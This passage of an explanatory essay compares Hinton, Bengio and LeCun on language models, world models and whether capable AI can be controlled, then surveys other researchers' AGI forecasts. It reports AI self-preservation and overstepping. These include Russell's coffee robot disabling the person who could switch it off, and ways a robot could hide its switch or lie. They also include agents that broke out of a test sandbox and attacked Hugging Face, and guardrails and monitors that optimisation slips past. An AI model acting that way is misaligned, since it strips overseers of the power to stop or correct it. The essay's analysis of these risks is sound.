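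*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) addressed that problem. LeCun was a co-author, along with researchers from his company, AMI Labs, and from New York University and other institutions. They stacked several JEPAs so that the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. In a simulation where a four-legged robot had to cross a maze, the upper levels tracked the robot's position but not its legs, so they could plan a route without planning each step. Using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%, but adding a fourth lowered it to 63%. Three levels did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to train them. The team also compared its plans with recordings of what real robots had done, but no real robot carried out the plans.

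LeCun's own architecture, JEPA, also seems to benefit from scale, though he mocks the industry's faith in it. The largest JEPA predictor comes from Meta, his former employer. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on recordings of 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as computing power increased, and larger models succeeded more often on a real robot arm. Models with at least 2 billion weights kept hold of an object after grasping it, while smaller ones often opened the gripper by accident.

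*La-JEPA* (November 2026) shows how fragile the skills still are. On 20 simulated tasks, the model succeeded 95.2% of the time in tidy scenes but 56.5% of the time when the surroundings varied at random. Training it on 30 more tasks lowered its success rate in the varied surroundings to 49.9%. LeCun criticises robots based on language models for the same sort of fragility.

JEPAs have become good at short tasks with a few objects, mostly in simulation. They are still far less capable than a house cat, so LeCun's own approach has not yet passed the test he sets for language models. This is only weak evidence against JEPA, which has had much less funding than language models, but it means that the case for JEPA rests more on theory than on results.

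World models don't have to be JEPAs, either. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that generates up to a minute of detailed video and keeps improving with more computing power. PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, is a compromise that predicts an internal representation and then turns it back into video, so that people can compare the prediction with what happens (WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026)). LeCun wants to abandon image generation as a route to understanding the real world. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study that gives him some support, in which training a model to predict, rather than to reconstruct images, made its representations useful for choosing actions. But even if he is right that AI needs world models, he could be wrong about how to build them.

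### The exception LeCun made in Seoul

In an interview while still at Meta, LeCun called language models a talking encyclopedia that could not reason or plan complicated sequences of actions (SBS, *진짜 혁명은 아직 오지도 않았다" 세계 최고 AI 석학의 경고*). By October 2026 he had narrowed this criticism, saying in Seoul that current AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

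The exception is broad. Someone who writes a new proof or a large program has to plan many steps, notice mistakes and produce something that was not in any book. If language models can do this in two fields, writing one token at a time does not in itself prevent it. In May, LeCun had quoted a saying attributed to the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know" (The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026)). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month after Seoul meets that standard rather well, since there was no existing proof to repeat.

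LeCun explains the exception by saying that mathematics and code consist of predictable sequences. This is hard to believe of a proof that had eluded mathematicians for so long. A better explanation is that software can check the answers, so a model can learn from millions of its own attempts. If models were good at mathematics because it is written in symbols, they should be about as good at philosophy, which is written in words, but in METR's test they judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. If they are good at it because answers can be checked, the next fields they master will be those with a dependable test of success, which could include robotics once simulations are realistic enough.

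Much of LeCun's case still holds despite the exception. Whether or not they can do mathematics, language models still need far more examples than people do, generally stop learning once they are released, and are much worse with objects than with symbols. He had already made the same distinction in March, saying they were getting "really good at generating code" but that this would not lead to human-level intelligence (The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

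### Are they still language models?

The systems LeCun criticises have changed since he began criticising them. His data argument is about large language models in the narrowest sense, which learn only to predict text, and he may well be right that these would never have reached human-level intelligence. But the leading systems of 2026 are also trained by trial and error, use tools, and often work with images and sound.

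LeCun does not think that such additions change much. In the 鉅亨網 interview, he described tools and self-checking as patches on the outside of a system that still learns in the same basic way. That is a fair description of a search engine added to a chatbot, but less so of training by trial and error, which changes the model's weights and produced most of the progress in mathematics. These models still write one token at a time, so they remain language models in a broader sense, and the past year's results count against his prediction if the term is used that way.

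The dispute could be impossible to settle if it depends on what counts as a language model. Suppose a company trains one network on text, video and robot movements, and it learns to clean a strange kitchen. LeCun could say that it succeeded because it had acquired a world model, and his opponents could say that it was still a language model, trained on more kinds of data. A fairer test would be whether machines can reach human-level skill in the physical world through extensions of the present method, which trains models to predict tokens and pixels. LeCun will have been right if developers first have to abandon that method and train models to predict abstract representations.

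### How soon, and how suddenly

LeCun gives no date for human-level AI, but he has made predictions about the path to it. In October 2025 he told a conference in Seoul that AI centred on language models would reach its limits within five years and that world models would take over, ZDNet Korea reports. That prediction runs until 2030. In the 2026 interview he said that by early 2027 everyone would see the need for a new approach, although nobody might have found one that works by then. This seems unlikely to come true in the few weeks left, given that the head of AI at Meta is announcing that superintelligence is arriving. His remark to SBS that performance was levelling off already looks wrong, at least in mathematics.

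He also expects progress to be gradual. He said in Seoul that AI improves in different fields at different times, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take over (박). The events of 2026 support his claim that progress is uneven, since machines can prove major theorems but still struggle to pick up a box. But gradual progress can be fast, as the rise in FrontierMath scores showed.

AI research relies mainly on the two fields that LeCun made exceptions for, so machines are more likely to help find whatever language models lack. Someone would still have to test the results on real robots, though, and physical tasks such as picking up a cup would take a robot arm as long as before.

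## Whether machines more capable than people could be kept under control

If LeCun is right about language models, the machines that Hinton and Bengio fear are further off, but they could be just as dangerous once someone builds them. The argument that they would be dangerous has four premises, none of which depends on the technique:

1. Very capable AI systems will act in pursuit of goals.
2. Whatever the goal, it usually helps to stay switched on and to gain resources.
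3. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend.
4. When such a system's goals conflict with what people want, the more capable side may prevail.

If all four are true, people could lose control to a machine that nobody designed to take it. Words like "goal" don't imply that the machine has feelings. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio compares using such words to saying that a plant seeks sunlight.

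Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate, or instrumental, ones, such as surviving and acquiring resources. Suppose switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among ten others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the eleven, there is a ten in eleven chance that staying on serves that goal better. But developers don't pick goals at random, and they could pick one that a machine can meet while switched off. Instrumental convergence is therefore only a tendency, and the danger depends on how well people can set the goals.

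### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued against this fear in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. In their view, people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence, like horns, helps an animal reach its goals but does not supply them. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and AI systems never went through natural selection. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun worried more about AI weapons and lost jobs, and expected even an army of superintelligent robots to remain under human command.

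This is a good answer to films in which a computer turns on its makers once it is clever enough, but not to instrumental convergence, which requires no drive to dominate. A machine could harm people while pursuing some other goal, just as people who drain a marsh to build houses harm the frogs there without having anything against them.

Stuart Russell made that objection when LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and Bengio joined the argument that followed. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, on the forum LessWrong, is a transcript of the exchange. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If fetching the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person interferes, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if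 it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. A robot that maximises its reward will therefore press the button, even without hatred or a built-in instinct to survive.

Zador replied that attacking people is rarely the best plan, because they fight back. He said a robot powerful enough not to worry about that could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off should also be avoided. Zador had a point about violence, but the argument depends only on a machine keeping people from stopping it.

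### LeCun's safeguards

LeCun said he understood the coffee robot example. He wrote that it would matter only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

In Russell's example, a penalty of only 0.02 for pressing the button is enough to make the robot leave the person alone, because it lowers the expected reward for pressing to 0.98. But the robot could also lock the door, hide the switch or lie about where it is going, and each of these would need its own penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such exceptions to list, and that companies would be under pressure to sell the machines before they were safe.

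Russell's solution is to leave the machine unsure what people want. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan would help people, with a value of 1, and a 40% chance that it would harm them, with a value of −2. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot lets a person who knows whether the plan is bad stop it in that case, the expected value is 0.6, so the robot has a reason not to disable its off switch. Bengio liked the approach. It works less well if people judge plans badly, or if the machine becomes so sure of its own judgment that it expects to gain nothing from theirs.

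LeCun argued that people would have other defences if the safeguards failed. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, he said, it no longer has a reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off. This is true of an errand, but a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market never finishes, so it always has a reason to protect itself. He also pointed out that intelligence doesn't make a machine physically invulnerable, just as it doesn't stop a virus from killing a person. That is more reassuring about a robot than about a program, since copies of a program can run in several data centres at once.

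His most ambitious defence was a police force of AI systems built only to stop rogue ones. He expected them to win every time if they had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. That expectation is reasonable for chess, where both sides play the same game, but less so for a conflict without rules, where the attacker can choose where to strike and the defender has to guard everything. The police systems would also need the right goals, so people would still have to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals.

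LeCun's best argument is that people have long experience of correcting bad goals when they teach children and write laws for companies. He expects machines to be easier to correct, because engineers can change their objectives directly. His example was Facebook, which stopped trying to maximise clicks when the side effects became clear. Russell thought the example proved his own point, since a large company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system.

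They were both right about Facebook, which made the mistake and then fixed it. For machines more capable than people, the main question is whether anyone would get the chance to fix a mistake. A machine with the wrong goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because it would then be less likely to achieve the one it has now. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton said in October 2026, according to Common Dreams.

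LeCun also claimed that something can threaten humanity's existence only if it is designed to. Russell replied that nobody had designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger the climate, yet they had known about global warming for decades and fought off attempts to limit it. But companies have people inside them who can object or go to the press, and governments can still tax or close them. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on whether people would keep similar power over it.

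Bengio thought people would probably learn to set the right goals, but that this was not certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, so people can agree that a disaster is very unlikely and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

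### The Hugging Face incident

In the 2019 thread, LeCun gave another reason to be calm, which was that almost no AI system was autonomous. He said developers trained a system to optimise an objective, but the trained system then did its job without regard to that objective. Since then, companies have released agents that plan and act over long periods. Bengio agrees that developers use rewards only during training, but argues that a system trained by trial and error goes on behaving as if rewards were still coming.

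He gives two possible causes for behaviour that looks like self-preservation. Staying in operation helps a model achieve most goals, and models also learn from human writing, which is full of people trying to survive. If the models are mainly imitating people, developers might solve the problem by changing the training text, but if the behaviour comes from pursuing goals well, it should get worse as the models improve.

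All three winners have discussed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible (AI Safety Newsletter, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Hundreds of agents had broken out of an environment for testing their cybersecurity skills. They took more than 17,000 actions, which Hugging Face said no human attacker could manage, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

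LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. Bengio wrote that in that summer's incidents, agents had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. These descriptions can both fit the same events if the agents used means nobody had approved to pursue the task they had been given. Russell's robot goes wrong in the same way while carrying out its instruction to fetch coffee.

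LeCun's diagnosis undermines part of his 2019 argument. He said then that only incredibly foolish people would build powerful machines without proper safeguards, but he now says that one of the world's leading AI companies used "horribly designed" sandboxes. He can still argue that good engineers would have prevented the attack, and they probably would have. But anyone who relies on good engineering to keep people safe also needs a reason to expect it from the companies.

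Hinton compares the incident to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, a Romanian report on an interview he gave The Guardian, he predicts an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027. It might be an attack that causes a huge power cut or paralyses the financial system for a week. He thinks people would recover and finally pay attention. If so, LeCun would be partly right that societies learn from accidents before the worst one happens. In 2019, LeCun compared AI to early jetliners, some of which lost their wings. Engineers could study the wreckage and build better aircraft, but Hinton stresses that people would get no second attempt after an AI takeover.

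### Bengio's scientist without goals

Each winner has proposed a remedy, and Bengio's is a system with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything. It could also supervise agents by estimating the chance that an action would cause harm and blocking it if the chance was too high.

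A system that only makes predictions could still influence the world through them. Suppose that if it announces a 20% chance of a bank run, the real chance is 20%, but if it announces 95%, customers panic and the real chance becomes 95%. Both forecasts are accurate. A common way to score forecasts is squared error, where lower is better. When a forecast p is accurate, its squared error averages p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and about 0.05 for the 95% forecast. A system that chose its forecasts to get the best score would therefore announce 95% and cause the panic.

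Bengio's organisation, LawZero, therefore wants a predictor with no incentive to influence events through its predictions, which it calls "consequence invariance". One way to work towards this would be to score the system only on events its forecasts couldn't have affected, such as past ones. The system would also learn to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it could explain what people write without adopting their goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* distinguishes predicting how an agent would deceive people from being an agent that deceives them.

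The best-known objection to AI without goals predates Bengio's proposal. In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete systems that only give advice, because agents can act without waiting for a person and can learn from the results. A company could also turn an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would earn the company the most money and taking that action. So Scientist AI would be safe only if its owners or a law prevented such use.

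Using the predictor to supervise agents would avoid some of this, since companies could keep their agents. But the limit on risk would have to be very strict. Suppose it allowed any action with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and agents took 17,000 actions at that limit. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one action causing serious harm would be about 82%.

### Hinton's mothers and LeCun's guardrails

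Hinton would let machines have goals and make sure they care about people. He told a conference in 2025 that he knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025). He repeated the idea in Tenerife in October 2026, saying that people would be "toast" if machines did not care about them.

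IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* notes that researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligent system put human safety first. If they found one, instrumental convergence would become an advantage. A machine that cared about people would have reason to preserve that goal even if it could rewrite its own program, just as a mother would refuse a pill that made her stop loving her child. But a machine that cared about people in slightly the wrong way would protect that goal too, so even a small mistake would be hard to correct.

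Mothers also often overrule their babies. Hinton's proposal is meant to help people survive alongside machines they no longer control, so someone who wants people to remain in charge might not consider it a success.

In August 2025, LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, objective-driven AI. In that approach, which builds on LeCun's world-model design, the machine would have to score every plan before acting on it. Engineers would build guardrails into the score so that the machine rejected any plan it predicted would hurt someone. Chatbots, by contrast, behave well mostly because of habits they acquired in training, which a cleverly worded request can sometimes get around.

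Such a guardrail is only as good as the machine's ability to recognise harm, and a search for the best plan tends to find the harmful plans the guardrail misses. Suppose the machine considers 10,000 plans, half of them harmful, and the guardrail catches 99.9% of the harmful ones. About five get through. If cutting corners makes a plan faster, those five will tend to score best, and the machine will probably pick one of them. So a machine with this guardrail may still cause harm nearly every time it chooses a plan.

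LeCun had suggested in the 2019 thread that a second AI could judge the first, as in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network makes fake images and another learns to spot them. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a network against a judge that never changes does not work. A judge that kept learning would do better, provided people could find its mistakes before those mistakes did serious damage.

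None of the three remedies has been shown to work on a machine more capable than people. LeCun's is also meant for a kind of AI that is still at an early stage of development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the kind of AI he calls a dead end, so for now he has to rely on better sandboxes.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% risk that AI will cause human extinction within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that this estimate was "not grounded on science" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that he gives numbers to show the risk is serious.

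Huang is right that no data could produce such a figure, since nobody has built a superintelligence. The figure is Hinton's judgment, and the difference between 10% and 20% isn't a measured one. But a lack of data doesn't make the risk small, and people who put it near zero are also relying on judgment. The bus comparison shows that 10% would be a large risk, though it leaves out what people would give up by not building such AI, such as new medicines. Hinton would slow AI down. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there is a "significant chance" of extinction and that people are putting far too little effort into preventing it.

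At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the audience voted on a similar question, whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. Mitchell argued that past fears about AI had been overblown and that the new ones were speculation. Support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won, because the side that gains votes wins a Munk Debate, but a shift of three points is weak evidence of who had the better arguments. The motion also did not specify how large a risk has to be to count as a threat, so a voter who put the risk at 1% could reasonably have voted either way.

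### What the three have signed

In 2015 all three winners signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, as Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out at the time. LeCun has parted ways with the other two on every major appeal since 2023, apart from one that Hinton did not sign either:

| Document | Main demand | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
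| Open letter, 2015 | Research on beneficial AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety rules for the most expensive models | Supported | Supported | Opposed |
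| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | International body to oversee containment of AI that can hack | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |

Hinton was still at Google when the pause letter came out, and he told The New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise the company in public before resigning. The heads of the major AI companies also signed the Statement on AI Risk, which asked for no restrictions. The later superintelligence statement called for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that none of those company heads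 had signed the superintelligence statement by the end of October 2025.

Under SB 1047, a California bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. LeCun objected that the law would regulate research instead of harmful uses, and would discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their cost and size rather than how risky their use was.

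The containment letter comes closest to LeCun's view of the Hugging Face incident. About 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for common containment standards and a register of serious failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They also want developers to keep new frontier models off outside networks at first. LeCun did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. Someone who believes that could still support the letter, because it asks for better engineering. The signatories mainly add that companies' voluntary promises are not enough.

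## Where other leading researchers stand

Few leading researchers agree with any one of the three winners on all four questions. Most accept that machines could become more capable than people but disagree about when and how, and some think it is a mistake to compare the two. Many of these views came up in a single panel discussion in London on 6 November 2025.

### Six answers to one question

The six speakers had just won the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering for their part in modern AI. Besides Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, they were Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet and co-founded World Labs. Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times asked how many years it would take for machines to match the intelligence of a person "or even a clever animal like an octopus". The Singju Post has a full transcript.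 It credits some answers to the wrong speakers, but Morris (2025), in *Why Some AI Leaders Say Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, and PYMNTS's *AI Execs Say Tech Already Surpasses Humans in Some Ways* help to sort them out:

| Speaker | Answer | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | No single event; perhaps a new paradigm in 5 to 10 years, then more time | Timing and route |
| Li | Machines already beat people at some things, but parts of their intelligence will never be similar | Likeness to people |
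| Huang | "We're already there", and it doesn't matter | Usefulness |
| Hinton | A machine that always wins a debate, within 20 years | One skill |
| Dally | The wrong question; AI should complement people | Purpose |
| Bengio | Machines could do nearly everything people do; on one trend, an employee's level in about five years | Possibility and timing |

Huang meant that AI was intelligent enough to be widely useful, so he and LeCun disagree less than they seem to. LeCun had said much the same earlier in the session, when he argued that the uses of language models justified the investment in them. The only bubble he saw was the belief that such models would reach human level. He could also accept Hinton's answer, because a machine that won every debate would be skilled with language but might still be unable to clear a table.

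Two of the disagreements were real. Dally doubted that AI would ever be creative or empathetic, and Bengio answered that he saw no conceptual reason why machines couldn't do pretty much everything people can. Bengio and LeCun disagreed about how to get there. LeCun was waiting for a new design, while Bengio said the leading systems had changed so much that nobody should call them language models any more. Bengio got his five-year figure by extrapolating the growth in the length of tasks that AI can finish. He stressed that the figure covered only one kind of engineering work, and urged the audience to stay agnostic.

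Progress has since been faster than that projection. In August 2025, METR originally estimated GPT-5's task length at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about ten hours by November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's figure is about a working week, though METR measured it on a newer set of tasks.

A stronger version of Huang's answer does conflict with LeCun's. Four professors at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment for *Nature* that AGI has already arrived, according to Erika Johnson of the university. They claim that AI reasons and learns at a level comparable to people's, which goes further than calling it useful.

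### Those who expect it within a few years

The researchers in the next table all accept that machines could match people. They differ over when this will happen and what it will take:

| Researcher | Date of statement | Timing | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Language models, perhaps with one or two breakthroughs |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 | Not specified |
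| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Perhaps 2 years | AI that helps to build its successors |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Automated AI research |
| François Chollet | August 2025 | About 5 years | Deep learning combined with a search for programs |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | A way of learning that generalises better |
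| Oriol Vinyals | May 2026 | No date | Learning from experience |
| Richard Sutton | September 2025 | No date | Learning from experience |
| Gary Marcus | June 2026 | Not this decade | A different approach from language models |
| Song-Chun Zhu | September 2025 | No date | Understanding causes from little data |

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI was five to ten years off and that current systems were "nowhere near" it. By October he expected it in two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), which moved the midpoint of his forecast about four years earlier. He has not lowered his standard for AGI, which is that it must have every human cognitive ability. He proposes to test for it by giving a system only what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

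Hassabis's forecast depends on AI soon gaining capabilities it still lacks. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he listed these as continual learning, better memory and long-term planning, and said that nobody had yet solved the first. He was sure that large models like today's would be a key component of AGI, and thought they might be the only one. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that progress with agents has since made him more confident. He also admits that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention, which makes it harder to tell how much his private estimate has changed.

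Legg, his colleague at DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal" AGI, which could do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full" AGI, which could also invent scientific theories or compose symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, from December 2025, reports that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after the minimal kind, so in the early 2030s. Hassabis's AGI resembles Legg's full version, so Hassabis now gives an earlier date than Legg for full AGI. Under Legg's test for minimal AGI, a system would have to pass all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weak point.

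Amodei, who runs Anthropic, bases his forecast on a feedback loop in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He wrote in January that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In September, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of this loop.

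Amodei and Hassabis both lead companies that need investors. Fortune (2025) reported that some academics see such forecasts, and the accompanying warnings, as a way to attract attention. This possible motive is a fair reason to discount a company's forecast, but it doesn't explain Amodei's position well, because he now wants AI to improve more slowly.

It also has less force against Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself when he gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. He began his argument with mathematics, where he said AI had produced more advances in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine-learning research went the same way (BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon,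 OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026)). He granted that machine-learning research is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but pointed out that it also attracts far more money and attention.

His one-in-three estimate assumes that nobody slows development down, and it leaves a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year. It is also a personal judgment. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he warns that no quantitative model can give the probability of an AI takeover, although he calls the risk over the next three years high.

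The weak point is the step from mathematics to everything else. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Christiano can reply that AI does not have to plan weddings to speed up AI research. But his argument still requires machine learning to be enough like mathematics, and the two differ in how researchers check an idea. Software can check a proof with little computing, whereas testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. If a company has enough chips for only 100 such experiments a year, a million AI systems doing research can't run more of them. They can only help by choosing better experiments or finding tests that need less computing and still predict the results.

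### Those who think something is missing

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, because models generalise far worse than people do. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks current models resemble the first. They score highly on tests, but when asked to fix a bug they may introduce another, then bring back the original while fixing the new one.

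Developers could answer that they can give a model the 10,000 hours of practice. If they can train it on every kind of task that matters, poor generalisation makes training more expensive but doesn't stop the model from becoming capable. This works for programming, where practice problems are plentiful, but much less well for starting a company or handling an unprecedented crisis.

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objected in a September 2025 podcast interview that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an animal learns from what happens after it acts. He thinks that anyone who understood how a squirrel learns would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. His description of language models fits the first stage of training better than the later trial-and-error stages. But he wants machines that keep learning for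 as long as they are in use, and most released models do not.

Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, is closer to the optimists. He said in May 2026 that seven years earlier he would probably have called the current models AGI. According to The Decoder, he thought they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The Riemann proof suggests that models can now produce breakthroughs, at least in mathematics and with a human collaborator, but it isn't evidence that they can learn from experience.

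Chollet measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns. In August 2025 he cut his estimate from about ten years to five because he thought the newer reasoning models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems. His company, Ndea, combines deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. Given the pairs 2 → 5 and 4 → 9, it might find "double the number and add one", a rule that works for any number. The number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length, so Chollet wants a neural network to guide the search. Nobody has shown that this would work for problems as open-ended as most human jobs.

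The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the most outspoken critic in this group. His central claim is that neural networks fail when conditions differ from those in their training, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Marcus (2025), in *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, cited a study by Apple researchers as proof that reasoning models still had this flaw. In one test, models could move a stack of a few discs between pegs but failed with more discs, although the method stays the same. Critics of the study replied that the answers had become very long. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, and a model that can write a short program to list them has arguably solved the puzzle.

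Marcus also cited the collapse of some inflated claims about AI and mathematics, and that part of his case has held up poorly. His forecast is stronger because it uses the strict definition Hassabis gave in January. That definition included inventing a new theory of physics and matching an athlete's control of the body, and a machine could prove any number of theorems without doing either. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) sides with Hassabis's January position over the more hopeful one he took a few months later.

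Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, shares some of these doubts. According to a Guardian profile from September 2025, he opposes the idea that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu likes to contrast parrots, which repeat what they hear, with city crows that drop nuts in front of cars and wait for the traffic to stop before collecting them. The crow works out a chain of causes from very little data, and he wants machines to do the same. But a crow also inherits a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution, so it doesn't rely on its few observations alone.

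### Those who question the comparison or expect slow effects

Li told the London panel that aeroplanes fly, but not like birds. She thinks that human intelligence will always have a critical place in society, and that machines need "spatial intelligence", the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. Her comparison is a good reason not to expect AI to resemble people, but a poor reason to doubt that it could surpass them, since aeroplanes fly faster and carry more than birds without flapping their wings.

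Melanie Mitchell, who debated alongside LeCun in Toronto, questions what test scores show. In a 2025 study, she and her colleagues asked AI models to solve visual puzzles and state the rule behind each answer. Some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial patterns much more often than people's did. This is a serious objection to treating scores as evidence of human-like understanding, because a pupil who gets the right answer by the wrong method will fail when the questions change. The objection matters less where software checks each result.

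The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in September 2025 that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous by watching videos of people, because this approach neglects touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and engineers have no record of touch comparable to the internet's stock of text and images. They could collect one, but they would need new sensors and a great deal of time. His argument is a reason to expect slow progress in manual work, but it has little bearing on how soon AI will do research at a computer.

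Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2025 that people overhype AGI and that the ability to use AI matters more. This is mainly advice about what to work on. A person deciding whether to learn to use AI can follow it without knowing when AGI will arrive, but a government planning for unemployment needs to know when.

The most developed case that AI will change the world slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which both changed the world, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners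 had rearranged their factories so that each machine could have its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and expect people to keep control by deciding where to use it.

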